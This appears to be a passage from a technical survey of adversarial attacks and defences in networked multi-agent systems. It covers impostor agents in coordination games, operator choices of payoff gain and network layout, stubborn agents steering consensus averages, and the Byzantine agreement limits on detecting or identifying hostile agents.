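For a ring of ten with α = 0.3, a guaranteed 95 per cent requires β of about 17.6, although the exact formula shows that about 2.3 is enough. Waiting times grow exponentially with β, so if a designer relied on the guarantee, the agents would need around 10¹⁵ updates to escape from "all y".

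Zhang and Vasconcelos find that, for a given number of links, agents coordinate most reliably when the links are evenly distributed. The later paper proves this for small β and for very large networks. None of these results includes an attacker, so how quickly an attack takes hold at moderate β is still known largely from simulation.

### An attacker who wants the lowest total payoff

An attacker can do more damage by getting linked agents to play different actions than by converting everyone to y, because a link between two y agents still yields a payoff of 1, while a link between an x agent and a y agent yields 0. Paarporn and colleagues study an attacker who wants to minimise efficiency and can plant both impostors that play x and impostors that play y.

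Attackers differ in two abilities. An *informed* attacker knows the network and can choose which agents to influence, while an uninformed one can't place its impostors strategically. A *static* attacker places its impostors once, while a *dynamic* one can move them as the agents' actions change. On a ring that grows without limit, with α between 0 and 1, each combination of these abilities can force efficiency down to the following level.

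| Attacker | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Static, uninformed | 1 if γ < α, otherwise (1 − αγ)/(1 − α²) |
| Static, informed | 1 − γ/(1 + α) if γ ≤ α, and below 1/(1 + α) if γ > α |
| Dynamic, uninformed | 1/(1 + α) for any γ > 0 |
| Dynamic, informed | below 1/(1 + α) for any γ > 0 |

The figure for the static, uninformed attacker assumes the placement that is best for the agents, in which some impostors sit side by side and hold a solid run on y, while the rest are too thinly spread to hold anything. It is therefore the minimum damage such an attacker will do, and a random placement may do more. If an attacker scatters 200 impostors at random over a ring of 1,000 agents, there will be on average between one and two places where four agents in a row each have an impostor, which is enough to hold a run at α = 0.3.

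An informed static attacker with γ below α does best by concentrating its impostors. To keep a long run of consecutive agents on y, it must place impostors beside a fraction α of them, so it can convert a fraction γ/α of the ring. Each conversion reduces that agent's share of the maximum by a fraction α/(1 + α), so the system loses a fraction γ/(1 + α) of the maximum in total.

The dynamic, uninformed attacker reaches "all y" at any α below 1, not just below 1/2. This is because it may keep some impostors beside the same agents permanently while it moves the others. When x tries to return, each agent with a permanent impostor switches at a cost of 1 − α, except that one of them can go last and switch for free. With T permanent impostors the threshold becomes T/(T + 1), so ten are enough at α = 0.9, however long the ring. (The published proof describes these switches as free, but the threshold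 in it fits a cost of 1 − α each.)

Static and informed, the attacker gets efficiency down to 1 − γ/(1 + α). Dynamic and uninformed, it gets 1/(1 + α). The two are equal when γ = α. Below that point the ability to move is worth more to the attacker than knowledge of the network, and above it knowledge is worth more. With α = 0.5, the formulas and the optimisation behind them give these efficiencies:

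| Fraction influenced γ | Static, uninformed | Static, informed | Dynamic, uninformed | Dynamic, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2/7 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 6/7 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Paarporn and colleagues suggest that an operator could use this comparison to decide whether to hide the network from attackers or to stop them from moving. Stopping movement seems more useful against a weak attacker, but the comparison has the same weakness as all these results. It treats "all y" as the moving attacker's result no matter how few impostors the attacker has or how long the agents take to get there.

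Their simulations of the dynamic, uninformed attacker show the problem. They used β = 25, random starting actions and thirty runs of a million updates for each ring size. At α = 0.5, the average efficiency was 0.722 with ten agents and 0.678 with 20 or 30, while the theoretical value is 0.667. Exactly these averages would result if five of the thirty runs with ten agents, and one of the thirty on each larger ring, had settled on "all x" and the others on "all y". At β = 25, an agent leaves "all x" with a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰ per update, so a run that settled there would have stayed.

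### The floor on efficiency

The most damaging pattern on a ring alternates short runs of y with pairs of x agents. The attacker wants as many borders between the two conventions as possible, but a run of y that is too short cannot be held. The shortest one has

ℓ* = ⌈(2 + α)/(1 − α)⌉

agents. One repetition of the pattern has ℓ* + 2 links. Of these, ℓ* − 1 join two y agents and pay 1 each, one joins two x agents and pays 1 + α, and the two at the borders pay nothing. The lowest efficiency that any of these attackers can force on a large ring is therefore

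(ℓ* + α) / [(1 + α)(ℓ* + 2)].

With α = 0.5, ℓ* is 5. Each group of seven agents, five on y and two on x, earns 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 from its links, out of a possible 7 × 1.5 = 10.5. Efficiency is about 0.52, compared with 0.67 for "all y".

A static attacker must influence six of every seven agents to achieve this. All five agents on y need an impostor, and the pair on x needs one that plays x, or it would join its neighbours. A dynamic attacker needs only two of every seven, plus one extra impostor for the whole ring. It guards the two ends of each run of y, so that the run shrinks only at a cost of 1 − α per agent. If a run is lost anyway, it uses the extra impostor to restart it, at a cost of 1 + 2α. The run survives in the long run if losing it is no easier than restoring it:

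(ℓ − 1)(1 − α) ≥ 1 + 2α,

which gives the same minimum length ℓ*.

The pairs on x need no guards when α is at least 0.5. Losing a pair takes α and restoring it takes 1 − α, so the attacker can repair the damage afterwards. When α is below 0.5, each of these pairs also needs two guards, and the attacker has to influence a fraction 4/(ℓ* + 2) of the agents. A static attacker in this range can reach the floor only by influencing every agent.

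At exactly α = 0.5, the pattern, "all x" and "all y" tie for the highest potential under the static attack, at 12 per seven agents. Paarporn and colleagues count the worst of the tied outcomes, although the agents would spend part of their time in better ones. A slightly different α removes the tie but leaves the results similar. At α = 0.55, the runs of y have six agents, the floor is 0.53, and the attacker must influence a quarter of the agents if it can move its impostors and seven eighths if it cannot.

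Paarporn and colleagues started each simulation of the informed attackers in the target pattern. The results came close to the predicted floors as the rings grew, which shows that the patterns last for a million updates at β = 25. The simulations do not test whether an attacker could bring agents from "all x" into such a pattern in a reasonable time. The attacker would also need to see every agent's action at every step and move its impostors before the next update, which few real intruders could do.

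### Why better-connected rings become immune

A ring in which every agent has h neighbours on each side is immune to uninformed attackers, whether static or dynamic, if hα is at least 1. An x agent at the edge of a long run of y has h neighbours on each convention. It earns h(1 + α) from x and, with an impostor, appears to earn h + 1 from y. When hα is at least 1, y is no better even with the impostor, so the run has no free way to advance. Agents on the y side of the border can still move to x for free. With α = 0.3, the condition requires at least four neighbours on each side.

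Paarporn and colleagues state this result only for uninformed attackers, but for hα above 1 a comparison extends it to the others. If an attacker is limited to one impostor per agent, the attack that most favours y keeps an impostor playing y beside every agent at all times. Whatever the agents' current actions, any other attack makes the updating agent at most as likely to pick y. Even the strongest attack fails, because a group of t agents that switches from "all x" to y gains at most t from its impostors but touches at least ht links and loses at least α on each, so its loss exceeds its gain.

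If the attacker could attach c impostors to each agent, the same inequality would require hα to reach c instead of 1 for immunity. Paarporn and colleagues, in their work on fixed agents, raise the possibility of an operator who can alter the agents' payoffs. Such an operator could also reach the threshold without adding links, by making the agents act on a larger α.

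## Defending by changing the agents' rule or the network

Before deployment, an operator who expects an attack can prepare by changing the payoffs that the agents' rule uses or choosing which agents to link. Either change can protect the system against one attacker but expose it to another, so the right choice depends on what the operator knows about the attacker.

### Programming a different payoff gain

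An agent needs a value for the payoff gain to apply log-linear learning. So far the agents have used the true value α, but the operator can give them a different value, the *perceived gain* g. An agent then chooses as if the payoff for matching on x were 1 + g, although its actual payoff still depends on α. Paarporn and colleagues suggest that this change could be a software update.

When nobody attacks, "all x" is the only stochastically stable joint action at any positive g, and the agents keep to it more reliably when g is larger. In the ring of ten agents with β = 2, increasing g from 0.3 to 1.5 raises the long-run probability of "all x" from about 89 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

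*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) considers agents who always pick the best reply and whose payoffs may all differ. It proves that any such game is equivalent to one in which each agent follows or opposes the majority of its neighbours, provided that some agents are given extra neighbours that never change their action. This helps to show what a larger g does under attack. An agent on a ring with an impostor beside it follows the majority of its three apparent neighbours if g is below 1. If g is above 1, the agent behaves as though it had two more neighbours that always play x, so raising g past 1 has much the same effect as the operator adding impostors of its own.

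### Broad and focused attacks

Paarporn and colleagues test each value of g against two kinds of attack. In a *broad attack*, the attacker places one impostor beside every agent and decides whether each impostor plays x or y. In a *focused attack*, the attacker permanently fixes some but not all agents on x or y. The *risk* is 1 minus the efficiency, and the worst-case risk is the highest risk that any attack of that kind can cause on any connected network of three or more agents. The operator can therefore calculate the worst-case risk without knowing the network or the targets.

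For broad attacks, the worst-case risk falls in steps as g rises:

| Perceived gain g | Worst-case broad risk |
|---|---|
| (j − 1)/j < g ≤ j/(j + 1), for j = 1, 2, 3, … | 1 − j/[(j + 1)(1 + α)] |
| 1 ≤ g ≤ 3/2 | 1 − 1/(1 + α) |
| g > 3/2 | 0 |

When g is below 1, the attacker does most damage on a star, in which j + 1 outer agents are each linked only to one central agent. It places an impostor playing x beside one outer agent and impostors playing y beside everyone else. The j + 1 agents with y impostors have j links among themselves, so they add j + (j + 1) to the potential by playing y. If they switched to x, their j + 1 links would add (1 + g)(j + 1), so they stay on y as long as g is at most j/(j + 1). One link then joins agents on different conventions and yields nothing, while the other j links yield 1 instead of 1 + α. A higher g forces the attacker to use a larger star, in which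 the link that yields nothing is a smaller share of the total.

Once g reaches 1, the attacker can no longer maintain a mixture and can only convert everyone. A connected network of n agents has at least n − 1 links, so "all y" can match "all x" only if g is at most n/(n − 1). This limit is highest in the smallest network allowed, three agents in a line, where it is 3/2. An isolated pair would have a limit of 2, but the theorem does not cover networks that small.

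For focused attacks, the worst-case risk is

1 − (1 + α)/(1 + g) if g ≥ α, and 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + α) if g < α.

It is zero when g = α, because agents that act on their real payoffs choose the best response to whatever the attacker has fixed. In the earlier example of a central agent with two neighbours fixed on y and one on x, playing y gives a total payoff of 4. With α = 0.25 and g above 1, the centre plays x instead, and the total is 2.5. An attacker who knows g can choose the proportions of neighbours fixed on x and y to make the loss from this mistake as large as possible. If g is just above 3/2, the attacker can fix five neighbours on y and two on x. The centre then values x at slightly more than 5 and plays it, but it earns only 2.5 from its links, half of what it would earn from y.

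An agent should ignore an impostor playing y, which offers no real payoff, but should take a fixed agent playing y into account, because it is a real partner and matching it has some payoff. The agent cannot tell the two attacks apart, because in both it sees a neighbour playing y. Any g that makes it resist impostors therefore also makes it undervalue real partners on y.

Setting g below α never helps, since it increases the focused risk and cannot reduce the broad risk. If α is above 3/2, the operator can leave g = α and face no worst-case risk from either attack. If α is slightly below 3/2, raising g just above 3/2 removes the broad risk and adds little focused risk. With α = 1.4, for example, this removes a broad risk of 0.58 and adds a focused risk of 0.04.

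### A true gain of one quarter

The conflict is much sharper when x is only slightly better than y. With α = 1/4, the formulas give:

| Perceived gain g | Focused risk | Broad risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (the true gain) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Just above 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Just above 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Just above 5/6 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Just above 3/2 | 0.50 | 0 |

An operator equally worried about both attacks would choose a gain just above 5/6, which limits either risk to about 0.32. An operator who knows the network can often do better, because the table assumes the worst network at every step. A ring has as many links as agents, so a gain just above 1 defeats every broad attack on it. The focused risk is then about 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the same protection on an unknown network.

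### Choosing the gain at random

The operator can also draw the gain by lot and give the same result to every agent. Suppose the possible gains are g₁ < g₂ < … < g_M, with probabilities q₁, …, q_M. Paarporn and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected risks are

broad: the largest of (q₁ + … + qᵢ) × (broad risk at gᵢ)

focused: the largest of (qᵢ + … + q_M) × (focused risk at gᵢ)

where i runs over all the possible gains. A broad attack designed for one gain also works at lower gains, so its success depends on the chance of drawing that gain or less. A focused attack that exploits the agents' inflated view of x works at that gain or more.

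Suppose α = 1/4 and the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between a gain of 1/4 and one just above 3/2. A broad attack works only at the lower gain, so its expected risk is at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A focused attack causes avoidable losses only at the higher gain, so its expected risk is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No fixed gain does as well, because keeping the focused risk at 0.25 or less requires a gain of at most 2/3, which leaves a broad risk of 0.47. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the coin toss, since a fixed gain just above 2/3 lowers the broad risk to 0.40 with almost the same focused risk.

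Adding more gains improves the result further. If the operator chooses a gain just above 2/3 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 1/6 and just above 3/2 with probability 1/2, then by the same formulas the focused risk is still about 0.25, but the broad risk falls to 0.13. Paarporn and colleagues likewise find that a few gains improve the trade-off substantially, and that adding gains to the list never makes the best available trade-off worse. They have not identified the best trade-off that any list could achieve.

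All of these figures assume that the attacker may know the list and the probabilities but must choose its attack before the draw. If it could see the result of the coin toss first, it would launch a broad attack at the low gain and a focused attack at the high one, for an average risk of 0.55. The operator could guarantee a lower risk, 0.32, with a fixed gain just above 5/6.

The gain may also be hard to keep secret, because the agents' behaviour can reveal it. At β = 2, an agent with one neighbour on each convention and no impostor picks x about 62 per cent of the time if g is 1/4, and about 95 per cent if g is 3/2. An attacker who watched a few dozen of these choices could usually tell which gain the operator had drawn. The operator might respond by redrawing the gain at intervals, but the risk formulas describe the long run under a single gain, so they do not apply if the gain changes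 before the agents settle.

### Choosing the network when the attacker's aim is unknown

Collins and Brown keep the agents' rule fixed and let the operator choose the network. The operator must place m links among 2m agents before knowing what the attacker wants. The attacker may be an *advertiser*, which wants as many agents as possible to play y, or a *saboteur*, which wants the lowest total payoff. Collins and Brown call the saboteur malicious, but that word has another meaning in research on averaging. Both attackers plant impostors that play y, with no limit on the number per agent. As before, playing y lowers an agent's payoff by p.

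The operator chooses among three designs. The line connects m + 1 agents and leaves the other m − 1 isolated. The complete network puts all the links within a group of d agents, the smallest number that can hold them, and isolates the rest. The paired network divides the agents into m separate pairs.

Isolated agents are useful as decoys. One impostor is enough to move an isolated agent to y, which is what an advertiser wants, but this reduces the total payoff only by p. A saboteur would much rather convert a connected group, because that destroys the extra payoff on all the group's links.

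The line gives the best protection against a saboteur. No connected group switches as long as the number of impostors is below

⌈αm + (m + 1)p⌉.

The complete network needs fewer impostors to convert, ⌈αm + dp⌉, but an advertiser has little reason to attack it. The advertiser can gain one agent for each impostor by attacking decoys, whereas the connected group costs more impostors than it has agents. The group therefore stays on x until the number of impostors reaches

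2m − 2d + ⌈αm + dp⌉,

when the advertiser has so many impostors to spare that taking the group pays as well as taking decoys alone. This works only if the group is in fact that expensive. If it costs no more impostors than it has agents, the advertiser attacks it first, and the operator does no better than with the line.

Take 132 agents, 66 links, α = 1 and p = 0.75, values that reproduce the thresholds of 117 and 183 in one of Collins and Brown's illustrations. The highest possible total payoff is 264, counting what the agents at both ends of each link earn. The totals after an attack are:

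| Network | Saboteur, 116 impostors | Saboteur, 117 | Saboteur, 182 | Advertiser, 116 | Advertiser, 117 | Advertiser, 182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 215 | 82 | 33 | 215 | 82 | 33 |
| Complete | 92 | 92 | 43 | 177 | 176 | 174 |
| Pairs | 131 | 128 | 54 | 131 | 128 | 54 |

The line is the best of the three against either attacker when there are 116 impostors, but one more impostor converts the whole line at once. The pairs lose less to a strong saboteur because converting each pair takes three impostors, and losing one pair does not affect the others.

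Against a weak attacker, then, the operator hardly needs to know its aim. Collins and Brown prove that, below the line's threshold, the line's total against a saboteur is within 2p of the best possible. If the operator designs for a saboteur but the attacker is an advertiser, the fraction of the total lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. Between the two thresholds, the same mistake loses a large share of the total. With 182 impostors, an operator who had chosen pairs to prepare for a saboteur would keep 54 against an advertiser, while the complete network would have kept 174. Choosing the complete network and then facing a saboteur loses less in this case, since the operator would keep 43 instead of the 54 that pairs would have kept.

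The ranking changes when α + 2p is 2 or less, because converting a pair then takes at most two impostors. Against an advertiser above the line's threshold, the complete network is always the best of the three. Against a saboteur, the pairs are best when there are few impostors, and the complete network becomes best as their number grows.

### Why the line does well here

The success of the line is consistent with the earlier finding that sparse networks are easiest to convert, because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Earlier, the number of agents was fixed, so a denser network had more links. Here every design has the same number of links, so αm is the same for all of them. The thresholds of the line and the complete group differ only because of p, which an attacker has to overcome once for every connected agent. A line connects as many agents as m links can join together.

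The advantage is therefore only as large as p. With 66 links, α = 0.3 and p = 0.05, it takes 24 impostors to convert the line and 21 to convert the complete group.

Leaving out mixtures also favours the line. Collins and Brown justify this by assuming that the attacker keeps moving its impostors at random within a connected group. If the impostors stay in place, the line is much weaker than its threshold suggests. In the example with α = 1 and p = 0.75, an agent inside the line gives up 4.75 by playing y between two x neighbours, so five impostors are enough to keep it playing y. An attacker with 100 impostors could hold twenty agents in this way, with two other agents between each and the next, and make 40 of the 66 links worthless, even though the line should be safe from fewer than 117 impostors according to the threshold.

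### Networks that cannot be split

An operator might instead look for a network on which no attacker can keep the agents divided. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) work out when a network has this property. Their agents make no mistakes. Each adopts the action favoured by its neighbours' weighted choices plus an outside influence, such as an impostor, which can vary over time within known limits.

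The condition is that, however the agents are divided into two camps, at least one agent must prefer to switch camps even when the outside influence does all it can to keep that agent where it is. If this holds, the agents reach agreement with probability 1 from any starting point, whatever the influence does within its limits. If it fails for some division, a constant influence can keep the agents divided forever.

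A complete network passes this test against an attacker with at most one y impostor per agent. Suppose a agents play x and b play y. An x agent without an impostor keeps playing x only if (1 + α)(a − 1) is at least b. A y agent with an impostor sees b − 1 other y agents plus the impostor, so it keeps playing y only if b is at least (1 + α)a. Both conditions cannot hold, so one group always loses members. A ring fails the test when α is below 1, because an attacker can keep a run of adjacent agents on y while the rest stay on x.

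The agents may still agree on something other than x, however, and their agreement may not last. Arditti and colleagues distinguish three outcomes on networks that pass the test. If the influence is too weak to make any agent defy all its neighbours, the first agreement the agents reach is permanent. If it always compels at least one agent towards one action and cannot compel any agent towards the other, the entire network adopts that action. If it can compel agents in both directions at different times, an attacker can make the network switch between the two conventions forever.

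They illustrate all three outcomes with a network of seven agents, only one of which is open to influence. That agent's neighbours have a combined weight of 3. An influence that varies between −2 and 1 leaves the network settled on one convention, one that stays above 3 brings every agent to the action it favours, and one that can vary between −3.1 and 3.1 is enough to keep all seven switching. Because no group of agents can hold out against the rest, the network cannot stay split, but one captured agent can also change what all the others do.

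This makes repairs to a live network risky. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) measures how many agents change their choice after one random link is added. Coordination games are usually more stable than games in which agents prefer to differ from their neighbours. But if two conventions coexist, a single new link can sometimes lead all agents to adopt the same one.

### The fewest agents that control the rest

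*Controlling network coordination games* (Durand, Como and Fagnani, 2019) measures resilience differently, by how many agents someone would have to force onto one action before best replies led all the others to adopt it too. The larger this number, the harder it is for an outsider to overturn the existing convention.

The number of agents that must be controlled depends on the direction of the change. In a ring of ten with α = 0.3, an agent with one neighbour on each convention prefers x. An attacker must therefore force every second agent, five in all, to move the ring from x to y. To bring it back, an operator needs to hold only one agent on x, because its neighbours will switch, and then their neighbours. If all ten agents are linked to one another, the attacker needs six and the operator needs four. The extra links protect whichever convention is already in place, so they make the attack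 slightly harder and the recovery much harder.

In larger networks, neither side can expect to find the smallest controlling set quickly. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for a broad class of games in which an action becomes more attractive as others adopt it. Repeatedly adding the target with the greatest immediate effect is unreliable, because an agent may not respond until enough of its neighbours have changed. They propose a randomised search that starts with every agent under control and moves among controlling sets, favouring smaller ones. In their simulations, it finds better sets than the usual method of choosing the most central agents.

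An attacker could run the same search. If the search finds a small set of agents, the operator can easily confirm that the set is large enough, and so prove a weakness, by forcing those agents in a simulation and letting the others respond. But the search may never rule out a smaller set, so failing to find a small one is only weak evidence of safety.

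## How one agent steers an average, and how it can be identified

In a coordination game, an attacker often has to influence many agents before the rest change convention. When agents average their neighbours' values, an attacker needs only one stubborn agent, which never changes its value. In a connected network, every normal agent eventually converges to that value, however many normal agents there are.

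Suppose three agents are all linked to one another, and each normal agent replaces its value at every step with the plain average of all three. Two normal agents start at 0, and the third is stubborn at 10. The normal agents then move as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of both normal agents | 0 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 7.04 | 8.02 | 8.68 | 9.83 |

Each step closes a third of the remaining gap, because the stubborn agent's value makes up a third of each average. If that agent had followed the rule, all three would have moved to 3.33 at the first step and stayed there.

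The same thing happens in any connected network. Let D be the largest initial distance between a normal agent's value and the stubborn value, and let w be the smallest weight that any normal agent gives to itself or to a neighbour. An average cannot be further from the stubborn value than the furthest of its inputs, so no normal agent is ever more than D away. A neighbour of the stubborn agent gives the stubborn value a weight of at least w, so after one step it is at most (1 − w)D away. After two steps, that agent's neighbours are at most (1 − w²)D away, because each gives a weight of at least w to an agent that has already moved closer. If the most distant agent is L links away, every normal agent is within (1 − w^L)D of the stubborn value after L steps. Every further L steps shrink the largest distance by at least the same factor, so it tends to zero.

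*Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) proves this result with matrices. Giving the stubborn agent less weight only delays the outcome. If both normal agents in the example gave it a weight of 1 per cent, the gap would still halve about every 69 steps. Distance also slows the attack. On a ring where each normal agent averages its own value and its two neighbours', the gap eventually halves about every 21 steps with ten agents and about every 2,100 steps with 100.

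An attacker can also prevent agreement altogether by changing its value over time, so that the normal agents keep following it without settling.

### Several stubborn agents

Several stubborn agents with the same value have the same effect as one. If their values differ, each normal agent settles on a weighted average of them, and the normal agents' own starting values have no influence on the result. The lemma that Pasqualetti and colleagues use for a single stubborn agent also gives the final values here:

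(I − Q)⁻¹Rc

Here, I is the identity matrix, Q contains the weights the normal agents give to one another, R contains the weights they give to the stubborn agents, and c lists the stubborn values. Suppose a token starts at a normal agent and moves at random, with the averaging weights as its probabilities. Each stubborn agent's share of the normal agent's final value is the probability that the token reaches it before any other stubborn agent.

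The normal agents may therefore disagree forever. If five agents are connected in a line and the stubborn agents at the two ends keep the values 0 and 10, the three between them settle at 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

An operator could try to counter an attacker by adding a stubborn agent of its own. In the three-agent example, adding a fourth agent fixed at 0 and linked to everyone brings the normal agents to 5 instead of 10, which corrects only half the error. The operator would also have to know the right value in advance, which would make averaging largely unnecessary.

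### What the exchanged values reveal

The attack on three fully linked agents is easy to spot. The normal agents see every value that the stubborn agent should have averaged, so they can work out that it should have moved to 3.33. In a sparser network, an agent does not see everything its neighbours see, and a hostile neighbour can take advantage of this.

Suppose three agents, A, C and D, are connected in a line, with C in the middle. A starts at 0, and C starts at 10 and never moves. A cannot conclude that C is hostile, because D might have started at 20. An honest C would then have averaged 0, 10 and 20 and stayed at 10. At the next step A would be at 5 and D at 15, so C would still stay at 10. This continues indefinitely, so A receives the same values whether C is stubborn or C is honest and D started at 20.

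Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish detecting that some agent is misbehaving from identifying which one it is. Both depend on the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. They show that in a network of connectivity κ, every normal agent can detect up to κ − 1 hostile agents and identify up to (κ − 1)/2, rounded down, for almost any choice of averaging weights. Identifying F hostile agents therefore requires a connectivity of at least 2F + 1. These results assume that a hostile agent sends the same value to all its neighbours.

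The line has connectivity 1, so it does not guarantee even detection. A ring has connectivity 2, which is enough to detect one hostile agent but not to identify it. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, form a ring in that order. A starts at 0, B and D at 10, and C, which A cannot see, at 5. After one step, an honest D sends A the value 5, the average of 0, 10 and 5. B sends 10, which would be correct if C had started at 20. A now knows that something is wrong, but if B keeps its later values consistent with C having started at 20, A can never tell whether B or D is sending false values.

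Accidental faults are easier to identify. A deviation escapes identification only if it satisfies an exact equation at every step, which a random fault almost never does. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a connectivity of F + 1 is enough to identify F agents that fail accidentally.

Knowing the starting values also helps. In the line, C escapes detection only because A does not know where D began. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if an observer knows all the starting values, no single agent can depart from the rule unnoticed. For example, if a flock of robots has already settled on a common velocity, one robot cannot change it without being caught.

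However well connected the network is, the other agents cannot detect an agent that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule. They have no independent knowledge of the true value, and everything the liar sends afterwards is consistent with the false one. Pirani and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit on every distributed algorithm in which agents hold data that others need.

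An agent that lies about its starting value shifts the result in proportion to the size of the lie. In the earlier line of agents starting at 10, 16 and 28, the middle agent's starting value has 3/7 of the final weight. If that agent claims 37 instead of 16, the agreed value rises by 9, from 17.7 to 26.7. Where every agent has the same final weight, a given lie matters less as the network grows, whereas a stubborn agent eventually controls the result in a network of any size. Pasqualetti and colleagues suggest checking starting values against a known acceptable range, which would limit the size of the lie.

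### Three agents and one liar

Identification becomes harder still when a hostile agent can tell different neighbours different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, ask when the normal agents can end up with identical lists of everyone's values. They require two things:

1. All normal agents record the same value for each agent, including a hostile one.
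2. The value they record for a normal agent is the one that it actually holds.

With such a list, every normal agent can compute the same average or take the same vote without having to identify the hostile agents.

Three agents cannot achieve this if one of them may be Byzantine. Let C send its value to A and B, who then tell each other what they received. Consider three cases:

| Hostile agent | C sends A | B tells A that C sent | C sends B | A tells B that C sent |
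|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

When B is the hostile agent, C is normal and holds 10. By the second requirement, A must record 10 even though B contradicts it. When A is hostile, C is normal and holds 30, so B must record 30.

When C is hostile, it sends 10 to A and 30 to B, and each honestly reports its value to the other. A has the same information as when B was lying, so it must again record 10. B has the same information as when A was lying, so it records 30. The two normal agents have recorded different values for C, which breaks the first requirement.

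Pease and colleagues prove that even unlimited rounds of discussion do not solve the problem, because a hostile agent can keep sending whatever a normal agent would have sent in the case it is imitating. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the short version of the argument and warns readers not to trust informal reasoning of this kind without the full proof, because equally plausible arguments have led to false results.

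They also show that approximate agreement is no easier in this setting. Suppose a rule allowed two normal agents to agree on a time to within ten minutes. A sender could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A receiver that ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A receiver with a time in between would copy the other receiver's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. This would solve the exact agreement problem for three agents, which is impossible.

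### How many agents and how many paths

The argument extends to any number of hostile agents. Suppose some rule allowed a group of 3F agents to withstand F hostile agents among them. Three computers could then run the rule by simulating F agents each. If one computer were hostile, it would control only F of the simulated agents, so the other two would still agree. That contradicts the result for three agents, so at least 3F + 1 agents are necessary.

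That number is also sufficient when all the agents have direct links. With four agents and one hostile, the sender gives its value to the other three, who tell one another what they received, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the sender is normal and sends 10, each normal receiver has at least two 10s. If the sender is hostile and sends 10, 10 and 30, the three normal receivers all have two 10s and one 30 after the exchange. If the three values are all different, every receiver uses the same default.

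With more hostile agents, the procedure needs reports of reports. Lamport and colleagues' version takes F + 1 rounds, and for each value an agent wants to share it can require

(n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − F − 1)

messages. That is 3,024 for ten agents and F = 3, and about two quadrillion for 31 agents and F = 10. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, later found procedures in which the number of messages grows only polynomially. They also proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than F + 1 rounds.

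In most networks, some agents have no direct link to each other, so their values have to pass through other agents. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that agreement is possible exactly when F is less than a third of the number of agents and less than half the connectivity. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) also presents these two conditions as necessary and sufficient. This holds when links are two-way, but *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) points out that the conditions are inadequate when some links are one-way.

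The second condition comes from the need for separate routes. In a network with a connectivity of 2F + 1, any two agents are joined by at least 2F + 1 paths that share no intermediate agent. If a normal sender sends a copy of its value along each path, F hostile agents can corrupt at most F copies, so at least F + 1 arrive intact. The receiver can therefore safely accept any value that arrives F + 1 times. With only 2F paths, the hostile agents could corrupt half the copies and leave the receiver with a tie.

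On sparse networks, this second limit is much stricter than the first. The first limit would allow 333 Byzantine agents in a ring of 1,000, but the ring's connectivity is 2, so it cannot tolerate even one. A large ring where every agent has h neighbours on each side has connectivity 2h and can tolerate up to h − 1 Byzantine agents.

Dolev found that the limits are the same whether or not the agents know the layout of the network. When they don't know it, each relay adds to the message the name of the neighbour that passed it on. A hostile agent can invent the earlier part of a route, but the next honest relay records the hostile agent's own name. The receiver then looks for F + 1 copies whose routes have no names in common. F hostile agents cannot produce F + 1 such routes, however many false copies they send.

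Normal agents may reach agreement without ever finding out which agents lied. Dolev describes an agent that receives one value from a sender and learns that everyone else reports a different one. The sender may be faulty, but it and the receiving agent might instead be the only two reliable members. The agent can rule this out only by assuming a limit on F.

### Recovering the starting values from the record

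Normal agents can also ignore the value the averaging is approaching and work backwards to every agent's initial value. *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterative Strategies in the Presence of Malicious Agents* (Sundaram and Hadjicostis, 2011) establishes when this is possible. It also assumes that a hostile agent sends the same value to all its neighbours.

Each agent records everything it receives. Since the rule is linear, the record y has a simple form:

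y = O x(0) + M_S u

Here, x(0) lists all the starting values, S is a set of suspects, and u lists how much each suspect departed from the rule at each step. The matrices O and M_S depend only on the network, the weights and the set S. The agent tries each set of up to F suspects until it finds one for which some x(0) and u reproduce its record exactly.

The method works only if every explanation that fits the record gives the same starting values. Suppose two explanations gave different ones, and the agents in S misbehaved in the first and those in S′ in the second. Subtracting one explanation from the other would leave a difference in starting values that the agents in S and S′, at most 2F in total, could completely hide from the observer. For almost any choice of weights, they can do this only if they cut the observer off from part of the network. If at least 2F + 1 separate paths lead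 to the observer from each non-neighbouring agent, 2F agents are too few to cut it off, and the observer can recover all the starting values after at most n steps.

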